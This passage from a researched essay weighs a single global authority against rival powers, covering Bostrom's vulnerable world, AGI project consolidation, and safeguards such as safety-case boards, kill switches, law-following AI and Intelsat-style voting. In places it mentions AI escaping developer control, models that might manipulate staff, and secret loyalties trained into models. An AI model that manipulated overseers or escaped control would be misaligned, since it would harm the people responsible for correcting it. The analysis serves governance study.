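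Some goals are much harder than others to apply to an unfamiliar world. "Keep this group in power" needs far less interpretation than "govern justly". If goals do tend to drift or break down over long periods, the regimes that survive may be those that aim for little beyond staying in power.

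## Would a single authority be worse than a world of rival powers?

Even an authority that nobody could remove might be worth having if rival powers would otherwise destroy civilisation. The case for a single authority rests on dangers that no state can eliminate on its own.

### What one authority could prevent

Countries in an arms race each arm because they fear the others, so they can all end up poorer and no safer. Bostrom points out that this is costly even if war never comes. Part of what each government spends on its armed forces only offsets what its rivals spend. Rivals who want to stop need a way to check that everyone else has stopped too, whereas a single authority could forbid the race and enforce the ban.

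Bostrom thinks a singleton could also solve some stranger problems. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled one, a race to colonise space in which competing settlers burn up resources that everyone could have used. Competition might also favour societies or artificial minds that spread fast but live in ways nobody would choose, and a singleton could change the conditions that let them spread. Finally, one state or clique might win a decisive lead and keep the benefits for itself. People might do better to create a singleton by consent, and agree on how to share the benefits, before anyone is strong enough to impose one.

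### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A government could close its physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could ban glass, but there would still be glass everywhere. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy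 a city whatever the punishment.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
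- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

To count as devastation in Bostrom's sense, an event must do at least as much harm as killing 15 per cent of everyone alive, now about 1.2 billion people, or cutting world output by more than half for over ten years.

Bostrom thinks bombs that are easy to make would call for policing. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI systems check the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. At $140 a person, this would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, a little under 1 per cent of world output. But policing would not help with a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. Greater control over citizens might even make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have been between states that were good at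 taxing and conscripting their own people. To control such weapons, Bostrom thinks the world needs an institution that can overrule states.

He supports this with the history of nuclear weapons. Both superpowers knew that they might be annihilated, and eliminating most of their warheads could have saved them more than $10 trillion, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The same history could also support a more hopeful conclusion, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and only nine states have them. Rivals have managed this danger without removing it, though it is hard to tell how much of that was luck.

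Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that the hypothesis adds a reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true, but he gives no overall verdict on either.

Preventing catastrophe would require less than a single authority over armies, capital and research. The world would need to stop acts that almost everybody condemns and settle the few disputes that could end in devastation, but it would not need one body to direct investment or choose most research projects. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 was closer to what is required, although it would have lacked the force to stop a great power. But a body with that much force, and a camera on every citizen, could fairly easily take over the banks and laboratories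 later.

### No neighbours to put things right

Bostrom himself makes the main case against a singleton, which is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one state among many ruins itself, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees, pass on their technology or give its people an example to copy. A singleton would have no other states around it to do any of this.

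The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, and their rule ended because Vietnam invaded. If a world authority did the same, there would be no outside country to stop it. But other countries can't be relied on to intervene. None invaded China to stop the famine under Mao, and Vietnam acted largely because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking Vietnamese territory.

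### Kant and Rawls on a world state

The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that separate states, even with the risk of war, were better than one power that absorbed the rest. He believed that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of independent states to keep the peace.

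Scholars disagree about what worried Kant about a world state. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating one by violence. Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence, so a violent beginning could not be what makes a state despotic.

On Fang's reading, Kant relied on public debate to restrain rulers, and a world state would weaken that debate in two ways. First, its business would be too remote from most people's lives to keep them interested. Second, its ruler would have no foreign enemies, and so less reason to allow economic freedom. A king with enemies needs a productive economy, so he has to leave merchants and manufacturers some freedom, and their prosperity helps to educate the public.

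Automation could undermine both halves of Kant's argument. If machines did the work, a king could compete with his neighbours without leaving his subjects free, and rivalry would protect the public less than it did in 1795. Machines could also apply the same laws everywhere, so a world despotism might never collapse into the anarchy Kant expected.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in thinking that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, with frequent civil wars as its regions tried to break away. The fragile empire would be violent but not permanent.

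A person can reject a world state and still object to the present arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* notes that Rawls condemned the injustice and poverty of today's international order, and that most liberal theorists want global institutions that limit what states can do. Koenig-Archibugi's *The controversial case for a world government* argues that a world government may be more plausible and desirable than its critics think, partly because problems such as climate change cross borders. Kant could accept that these problems are global and still ask what would restrain the government after it solved them.

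### Did rivalry make Europe rich?

Some economic historians think political division explains why modern economic growth began in Europe. In *The European Miracle* (1981), Eric Jones argued that mountains, forests and marshes separated Europe's many areas of good farmland, which made it hard for one power to conquer them all. Rulers had to compete for skilled people. When Louis XIV stopped tolerating Protestants in 1685, perhaps 200,000 of them left France, and many took their trades to England, Prussia and the Netherlands.

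Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) goes further and argues that Europe later succeeded mainly because no one rebuilt the Roman Empire. By his estimates, Rome once ruled around four-fifths of Europe's population, and no later state ruled more than about a fifth of it for long. In China, by contrast, one dynasty after another reunified most of the country. The Ming court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and no rival Chinese court could carry them on. When Portugal refused Columbus, he got his ships from Spain.

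Critics doubt that division mattered so much. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until well into the eighteenth century. He attributed Britain's later lead largely to conveniently located coal and to land and resources in the Americas. India was divided for long periods but did not industrialise first. China under the Song dynasty produced movable type and early gunpowder weapons while one government ruled most Chinese people. Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), accepts that division helped, but only because European scholars also belonged to one intellectual community. A writer banned by one king could publish in another country and still reach the same readers.

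Jones and Scheidel give good reason to think that rivals limit how long one ruler's mistake can last. They are less convincing on whether division causes growth, because their evidence comes so heavily from Europe. Europe's history was also very violent. The Thirty Years' War may have killed a fifth or more of the people in the German lands, though the survivors rebuilt. Early modern states competed with weapons that could not end civilisation, so their success is weak evidence of how such competition would go if a new technology could. Rivalry also does not always last. China's Warring States fought until one of them conquered the others in 221 BC and founded the empire.

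### Who would end up in charge?

80,000 Hours worries that people willing to seize power will tend to have other bad traits. If 1 in 100 potential leaders is ruthless, and a ruthless one is 20 times as likely as any other to win supreme power, then about 17 per cent of the winners will be ruthless. Both inputs are invented, and an election or a negotiated treaty might select people very differently from a coup.

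Now suppose that ten equal powers each choose a leader in this way. There is an 84 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is ruthless, and practically no chance that they all are. On average, 17 per cent of the world's people live under a ruthless leader whether there are ten powers or one, so selection alone doesn't make one authority worse. With ten powers, however, people can flee from one that has a ruthless leader, and the other nine can resist it. But a ruthless leader with nine rivals can also start a war with them.

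A decent leader might not stay decent. 80,000 Hours argues that once rulers were secure, they would have no incentive to keep serving most people and could break any inconvenient promise without consequences. It also considers some reasons for hope, such as the possibility that somebody might take power reluctantly to stop a reckless race to build unsafe AI, but does not find them very convincing.

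Abundance could also make a single authority less harmful. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, a ruler who gave away 1 per cent of output would be giving away as much as the whole world produces today, which could make everybody comfortable. But abundance would not give the ruler a reason to be generous. People would depend on a gift that the ruler could withdraw at any time, and they would have no way to bargain over it.

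Stalin's record counts against the hope that a completely secure ruler would have no need to jail critics. The Soviet police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, years after he had defeated his rivals in the party. Some historians explain these killings partly by his fear that foreign enemies would find allies inside the country, and a world ruler would have no foreign enemies. But rulers act on how secure they feel, and no ruler can be sure what his subordinates are planning. 80,000 Hours adds that spite or fanaticism could outlast every practical reason for cruelty. A regime would also have the usual reasons to repress people before it became secure.

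### The loss of moral diversity

Even a kind ruler could make a moral mistake permanent. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. When many people have power, some are likely to question what everyone else accepts and try something different, and others can see how it turns out. A small group might think harder about ethics than the public does, but it would draw on a narrower range of experience. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies, but they would last only as long as the singleton tolerated them.

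Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that sharing power avoids most of this loss well before everyone is included. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion is only about a tenfold increase. This reasoning assumes that every tenfold increase is roughly equally valuable. Even 100 million people could easily share a blind spot if they came from similar countries.

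Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an international AI project, the figure was 31 per cent. On this evidence, including every country might make authoritarian rule more likely, though expressing support for strong leaders in a survey is very different from voting to abolish elections.

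### Comparing the two risks

Suppose that a world of rivals has a yearly chance r of a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is:

1 − (1 − r)^T

If r is 0.1 per cent, this comes to 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a millennium. The 0.1 per cent is an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

Suppose also that a single authority would prevent all such catastrophes, but has a chance q of turning into bad rule that lasts. Let s be how bad that rule is compared with the catastrophe, so that s is 1 if they are equally bad. The authority is the better choice when:

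q × s < 1 − (1 − r)^T

The table gives the highest chance of bad rule at which the authority would still be the better choice.

| Assumptions | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' yearly risk 0.1%, bad rule as bad as catastrophe | 9.5% | 63% |
| Same risk, bad rule twice as bad | 4.8% | 32% |
| Same risk, bad rule half as bad | 19% | Any chance |
| Agreements cut the yearly risk to 0.02%, equally bad | 2.0% | 18% |

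In the first row, someone who thinks the authority has a 15 per cent chance of turning bad would reject it over a century but accept it over a millennium. This result depends on several assumptions that favour central authority, though it seems to make such an authority the natural choice for anyone who cares about the distant future.

The formula counts the chance of bad rule once, as if an authority that began well would stay good. If a good authority could later turn bad, its risk would also build up over time. With a 5 per cent chance of being bad from the start and a 0.05 per cent chance of turning bad in each later year, the total risk is 9.6 per cent over a century, about the same as the rivals' risk. Over a millennium it is 42 per cent, against 63 per cent for the rivals. If the yearly chance of turning bad were as high as 0.1 per cent, the authority would be no safer than the rivals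 over any period.

The formula also assumes that rivals never get better at avoiding catastrophe. If their yearly risk started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, their total risk would be only about 18 per cent, however long they lasted. Agreements can help to lower the yearly risk. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths, from about 70,000 at the peak of the Cold War to about 12,000 now. The risk has probably fallen by less than that, because the remaining weapons could still destroy most large cities. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the risk will rise sharply at some point unless the rivals can agree on much stronger controls than they have so far.

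The comparison also depends on whether people can recover. The 63 per cent is the chance of at least one catastrophe, which by Bostrom's definition could leave 85 per cent of people alive. If a catastrophe happened on average after every 1,000 years of normal life, and recovery took 100 years, civilisation would spend about 9 per cent of its time recovering. A 15 per cent chance of permanent rule as bad as the recovery years would then be worse, even over very long periods. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody recovers, and a single authority is again the better option over the longer horizon.

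Finally, trying to create a single authority could itself cause a war. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force would be dangerous while its opponents still had significant power, though he thinks trying to prevent one could also be dangerous. If an attempt at unification had a 10 per cent chance of causing the war it was meant to prevent, that alone would exceed the risk from a century of rivalry. 80,000 Hours argues that if everyone expected the winner of an AI race to rule, they would take bigger risks to avoid losing.

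### One AI project or several?

Governments may face a smaller version of this choice soon. Some plans would merge the leading Western AI companies into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar find it very unclear whether merging would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

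A single project would have no Western competitors, so it would have less reason to neglect safety in order to be first. Having fewer projects would also mean fewer chances for somebody to build an AI system that its developers could not control. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing this, the chance that at least one did would be about 23 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because companies that use similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could restrain the worst of the racing, and that competition has some safety benefits. Competing companies have a reason to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

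The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western compute could give the United States a bigger lead, which it could later use to pause at the most dangerous moment. But a merged project would be more bureaucratic and might be less inventive. In response, China could merge its own projects, blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, or try harder to steal the American models. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

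It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure than several. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would also have more buildings and employees for spies to get at.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would work more closely with the government, and no competitor would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse AI. A merged project could adopt rules to prevent these problems, but it could abandon those rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

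Their conclusion depends partly on how likely they think it is that AI will escape human control. They put the chance of disaster from this below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Suppose that merging the projects would cut this risk by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of lasting dictatorship. Merging would look like a mistake to somebody who puts the risk of disaster at 10 per cent, because that risk would fall by only two points. Somebody who puts it at 50 per cent would expect a fall of ten points and could favour merging, even if the two agreed about everything else.

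Even if several projects compete to build AGI, the result might be a single authority. Forethought's later note on world government argues that if an intelligence explosion were large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Earlier competition would not restrain the winner, and it would matter more who ran the winning project. In that case, the note favours a coalition of democracies over one company or one government, though it doesn't claim that this would be best overall.

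### Control or distribution

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers a wider version of the question in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay. Some dangers call for more control, such as restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies, while others, especially concentrated power, call for wider distribution. He thinks neither extreme would end well, and wants restrictions that deal with specific, measurable risks.

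He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security. Cheap AI programmers could fix bugs that companies now leave alone, and AI could watch a small hospital's network day and night. So he thinks distributing these tools is at least as important as keeping them from attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons. Refusing dangerous requests can delay the threat, but openly available models keep improving, so he would use the delay to build other defences, such as screening DNA orders and detecting new viruses early.

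This is a partial answer to Bostrom. If defences improve quickly enough, a technology that would otherwise have destroyed civilisation may turn out to be survivable without constant surveillance of everyone. This would not work for something like easily made bombs, where one successful attack destroys a city and no defence exists.

Barak also describes how control could lead to the disaster it was meant to prevent. In his example, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and security agencies. China stops releasing its models and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Each government has concentrated control at home, but the two are still rivals and now know less about each other.

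He has another objection to reserving powerful AI for national security. If a system is reliable enough for that, he argues, its developers should also be able to make a version that is safe for the public, because weapons, intelligence work and the training of new AI systems are the most sensitive uses of all, and a failure in a closed environment could go unnoticed. Wide distribution suits an AI company such as OpenAI, though he says the opinions are his own. The argument is weaker for biological weapons than for most other dangers, because a few hundred vetted officials are much less likely than a billion anonymous users to include somebody who wants to start a pandemic.

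## Can central control be designed so that it stays removable?

A single authority would be much less dangerous if people could get rid of it when it went wrong. Constitutions, treaties and company rules contain many devices for keeping power removable. Four questions help to judge whether such a device would work on a body that commanded armies, capital and research:

- Who can refuse to carry out its orders?
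- Who can see what it is doing?
- Who can dismiss it?
- Would these people keep their powers if the authority controlled the courts, police and computers that enforce them?

In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. That night 190 of the 300 members got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted unanimously to end it. Yoon lifted martial law within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. The Assembly had the legal power to stop him, but its members could use it only because many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and machines in the soldiers' place might have kept the members out.

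### Expiry dates and second signatures

An expiry date means that a ruler loses emergency powers unless somebody renews them. Roman dictators had to step down after six months, and for about three centuries they did. Then Sulla and Julius Caesar, who each commanded an army that had just won a civil war, held the office without that limit.

How well an expiry date limits emergency powers depends heavily on who can renew them. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. Congress could at first end an emergency by its own vote, but after a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 it also needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the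 resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60 per cent. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring renewal every two months, with the threshold eventually rising to 80 per cent, so that just over a fifth of legislators could end an emergency.

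If a legislature had a 90 per cent chance of approving each two-month renewal, emergency powers would have a 53 per cent chance of surviving six renewals and a 4 per cent chance of surviving thirty. In practice the votes would not be independent, because a loyal majority could approve every renewal. Ackerman's proposal to require larger majorities for successive renewals is meant to prevent that.

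Requiring several parties to approve a decision has a similar weakness, because it protects the public only if at least one of them answers to someone outside the central authority. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, which guards against one of them going mad. This does little to restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The logs and voting rules of the fictional committee in *AI 2027* likewise protected its members from one another.

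### Independent auditors, shared access and several suppliers

The US Constitution forbids Congress from cutting a sitting judge's pay. Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies and investigate misconduct inside them, have less protection. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them. A judge later found that he had broken a law requiring him to give Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

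An auditor also needs to understand what he is auditing. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment to help with this from the 1970s until 1995, when Congress stopped funding the office. Auditing would be harder if only a company or a president had the best AI, so Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends sharing advanced capabilities with several independent groups. AI companies already let some outside organisations test their models, but no legislature has a guaranteed right to AI as capable as the executive's.

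Governments have tried using several AI suppliers, but this protects a government from a company better than it protects the public from the government. The Pentagon signed contracts with four leading AI companies in 2025, which made it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. The contracts also made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic when the company refused the Pentagon's terms.

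Foreign suppliers would be harder for one government to control than domestic ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. These economies would start far behind, since by its estimate the United States controls about 75 per cent of AI compute, China 15 and the European Union 5.

### AI that follows the law

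Developers could also try to build machines that can refuse orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when the person in charge orders them to. They want governments to use only such agents for sensitive work, because otherwise an official could replace his staff with "AI henchmen" that would do anything he asked.

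One partial attempt to keep central control removable is Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which tells them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But nobody has shown that training a model to refuse would survive a determined effort by its owner to undo it.

An authority might also change the law that its AI systems follow. In March 1933, after the police had arrested many Communist members, the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliament's consent. An AI system that obeyed every valid statute would then have enforced the cabinet's decrees. As a safeguard, law-following AI therefore depends on courts that the authority does not control. It also depends on outsiders who can check that nobody has retrained the system.

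In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, and call for checks and balances among all four. They say their proposals rely on the institutions of liberal democracies, which a single authority would be likely to weaken.

### What divided armies achieve

Rulers who fear their own soldiers have long divided them. *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan's study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, describes how rulers there gave important commands to relatives and members of their own community. They also set up a second armed force beside the regular army, and several security agencies that spied on the army and on one another. The second force needed to be loyal, near the capital, and strong enough to fight the few units that plotters were likely to use, but it did not have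 to be able to defeat the whole army.

Erica De Bruin tested the method in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. She found that coups were less likely to succeed where the ruler had armed units outside the army's chain of command. This fits Singh's view of coups as coordination games, because plotters find it harder to convince a separate force that everyone is joining them, and that force's officers may lose their jobs if the coup succeeds.

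De Bruin also found drawbacks to rival forces. They did not deter coup attempts, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the short run because army officers resented it. Ghanaian officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 had complained that he favoured his presidential guard. A coup is also more likely to turn into a civil war when a separate force resists it.

The second force can become the threat. In 1984 Rifaat al-Assad, who commanded one of Syria's parallel forces, moved it against his brother, President Hafez al-Assad, who needed other units to stop him. Divided armies also tend to fight foreign enemies badly, because officers promoted for loyalty may be incompetent and units that distrust one another do not train together.

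Most coup-proofing makes a ruler harder to remove, because the rival forces it sets up all answer to him. To keep an authority removable, those forces would have to answer to different people. The US National Guard comes closer to this, since state governors normally command it, but the president can take it over, as Trump did in California in June 2025 despite the governor's objections.

The same would apply to automated forces. Two fleets of drones would restrain each other only if they ran on independently built AI and took orders from different people, but then they might fight each other.

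### A project that is easier to stop than to continue

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of all development of artificial general intelligence. The paper proposes ways to make this arrangement less dangerous, but takes no position on whether it would be wise.

The most important safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts, to which Congress would give binding legal authority. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each time the project wanted to begin the main training of a large model, move on to the later stages of training, use the model internally, or give it access to more systems, data or compute. For each approval, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is safe.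 If they could not, the project would stop there. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses, because nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025.

Anyone on the technical staff could also stop a training run immediately, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it. The request would go to a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Continuing the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order an immediate halt.

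Other measures deal with who can see what is happening:

- Teams would report at regular intervals, after every set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones.
- An urgent warning would go straight to the top. The model is a US system for critical intelligence that, in its first year, cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.
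- Employees who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue for them, so that they could stay anonymous.
- A special inspector general could audit the project, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

The rules make it harder to continue than to stop. The paper does not specify the board's size, but the main agencies the board is modeled on, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, have up to five members each. With five members and a two-thirds rule, a decision to proceed would need four votes, so any two members could block it. If no party could hold more than three seats, as on the nuclear facilities board, neither party could approve a dangerous step alone.

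However, the board would judge only whether a system was technically safe, so a president could get a reliable, obedient system through every checkpoint and then use it against his opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep decisions about its use away from the board, partly so that the board does not become too powerful itself. The paper leaves most of the problem of concentrated power outside its scope, although it recommends preparing for an attempted coup by people inside the project.

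The board would also depend on the government it was supposed to restrain. If it followed the nuclear model, the president would nominate its members and could leave seats empty. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. The nuclear facilities board has even less power, since the Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but need not accept them.

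### The Intelsat model

Foreign partners are harder to dismiss. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Hadshar suggest a way to involve them. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up under interim agreements in 1964.

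Each member's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system. The United States made the most international telephone calls and got 60.1 per cent of the votes. Every member's share could shrink as new members joined, but the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so it had to win over at least one European country. On certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members could not agree within 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

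The interim agreements also required the United States to call negotiations on permanent ones. The talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and began to transfer management away from Comsat, the American company that had been running the system. The dominant member thus gave up much of its control peacefully and on schedule.

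The Intelsat precedent is encouraging, but the United States was giving up something it expected to matter less over time. All the members thought the American technological lead would shrink, and the United States cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. Forethought accepts that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to make the same bargain. Intelsat also controlled no weapons, and armed forces had their own classified satellites.

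### Who would outvote the United States?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join later. Members would pay one or more companies to build AGI and agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

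The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that obeyed the rules would share 10 per cent, whether or not they joined, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies could buy shares but not vote.

The American government could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes. How much this restrained the United States would depend on who owned the other shares, assuming that unsold shares carry no votes:

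| Who can vote | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Countries own all the shares | 52% |
| Companies own half of the 23 per cent | 59% |
| Companies own all of the 23 per cent, or nobody has bought it yet | 68% |
| Only the founding members vote | 78% |

In the last two cases, the United States would have a two-thirds majority by itself. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement, and without it the allies might have no veto when the project began.

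Forethought proposes other safeguards besides votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for all the centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The 1946 plan for atomic energy would have spread its plants among many countries for a similar reason.

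These measures do better on the fourth question than Hastings-Woodhouse's board, because the British or Japanese government would not need an American court to enforce its rights. But soldiers who seized a data centre might disconnect the kill switch, and the switch could not erase a copy that somebody had already made. The computers running a model also need its weights in usable form, so whoever controls the building has a chance to steal them.

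The allies could also threaten to stop supplying the machines that make advanced chips, but this threat would lose much of its force once the United States had enough chips. The draft treaty nevertheless puts off permanent terms until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. If AI progress accelerated sharply, the United States might no longer need its partners by then. The allies would have more leverage if the deadline came before AGI.

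### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The Intelsat model still puts the development of AGI in one organisation. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, aims to keep several companies in several countries at the frontier. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it is a detailed scenario, but it describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

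The agreement has four main parts:

- **Monitoring.** Countries declare their AI chips, and inspectors and network taps at data centres check how companies use them.
- **Openness.** Companies publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios, for its *First look*, that they should be open about "everything but the model weights".
- **Limits.** Regulators ban the most dangerous research, and companies trade a limited number of permits for things such as computing capacity.
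- **Deterrence.** The United States and China can each destroy the other's AI compute, but would expect to lose their own in return.

Openness is the main protection against a small group taking over. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by an employee of the AI testing organisation METR, points out that a company would find it much harder to give its AI a secret loyalty if outsiders could read the training code. The post also says this openness would be very hard to achieve, because it would expose some of the companies' most valuable secrets and erase much of the American lead over China. It predicts a more limited system of outside auditors. Even full openness would leave gaps, because outsiders could examine most of the training data only with the help of AI, as one of the plan's authors acknowledges.

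The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan leaves out how governments would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, and everybody finds out because research is public. Whether companies may pursue it then depends on what most countries think, weighted by bargaining power. If bargaining fails, the treaty offers few options between arguing and destroying both sides' data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited people to suggest a better alternative.

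Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show that a country has broken the agreement but cannot give it a reason to stay in as its leaders and relative power change. The plan would cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, and many of the systems needed to check it do not exist yet.

### Would enforcement make governments stronger?

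Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, argues that a plan to stop companies concentrating power would give that power to governments, which have committed more of history's worst abuses than companies have. A state that could tap data centres and shut down 90 per cent of training compute could use those powers for repression. He thinks the plan's monitoring would detect countries that broke the agreement, but not officials who abused their powers while complying with it.

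The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the US government can already see into data centres, direct companies under the Defense Production Act and use export controls to stop them releasing models. It says the taps would spread power more widely by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see now. The plan also leaves the companies privately owned and lets more of them reach the frontier. When a commenter pressed the point, a co-author conceded that governments would be more involved than they are today, and that this was a downside for anyone who expected them to misuse their role.

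The reply is persuasive about who can see the information, but less persuasive about the political and legal risks of using power. As another commenter noted, a president who uses his existing powers against an AI company uses up political capital and may lose in court, as the Anthropic dispute shows. A government with permanent taps and a tested way of shutting down data centres could act faster and more quietly. Publishing companies' code would not reveal everything officials did with the taps.

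*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the chip rules with American rules on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and few people call that tyranny. The comparison works for counting chips but less well for reading what people do with them, because a pharmacy inspector does not learn what patients tell their doctors.

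According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would allow computing power equal to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for consumer services that kept no record of conversations. The equivalent of another 100 million chips could run services with a weaker promise of privacy, and 100 billion could run services with no promise of privacy. Guaranteed privacy would cover about a millionth of the total computing power. One of the plan's authors has said that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

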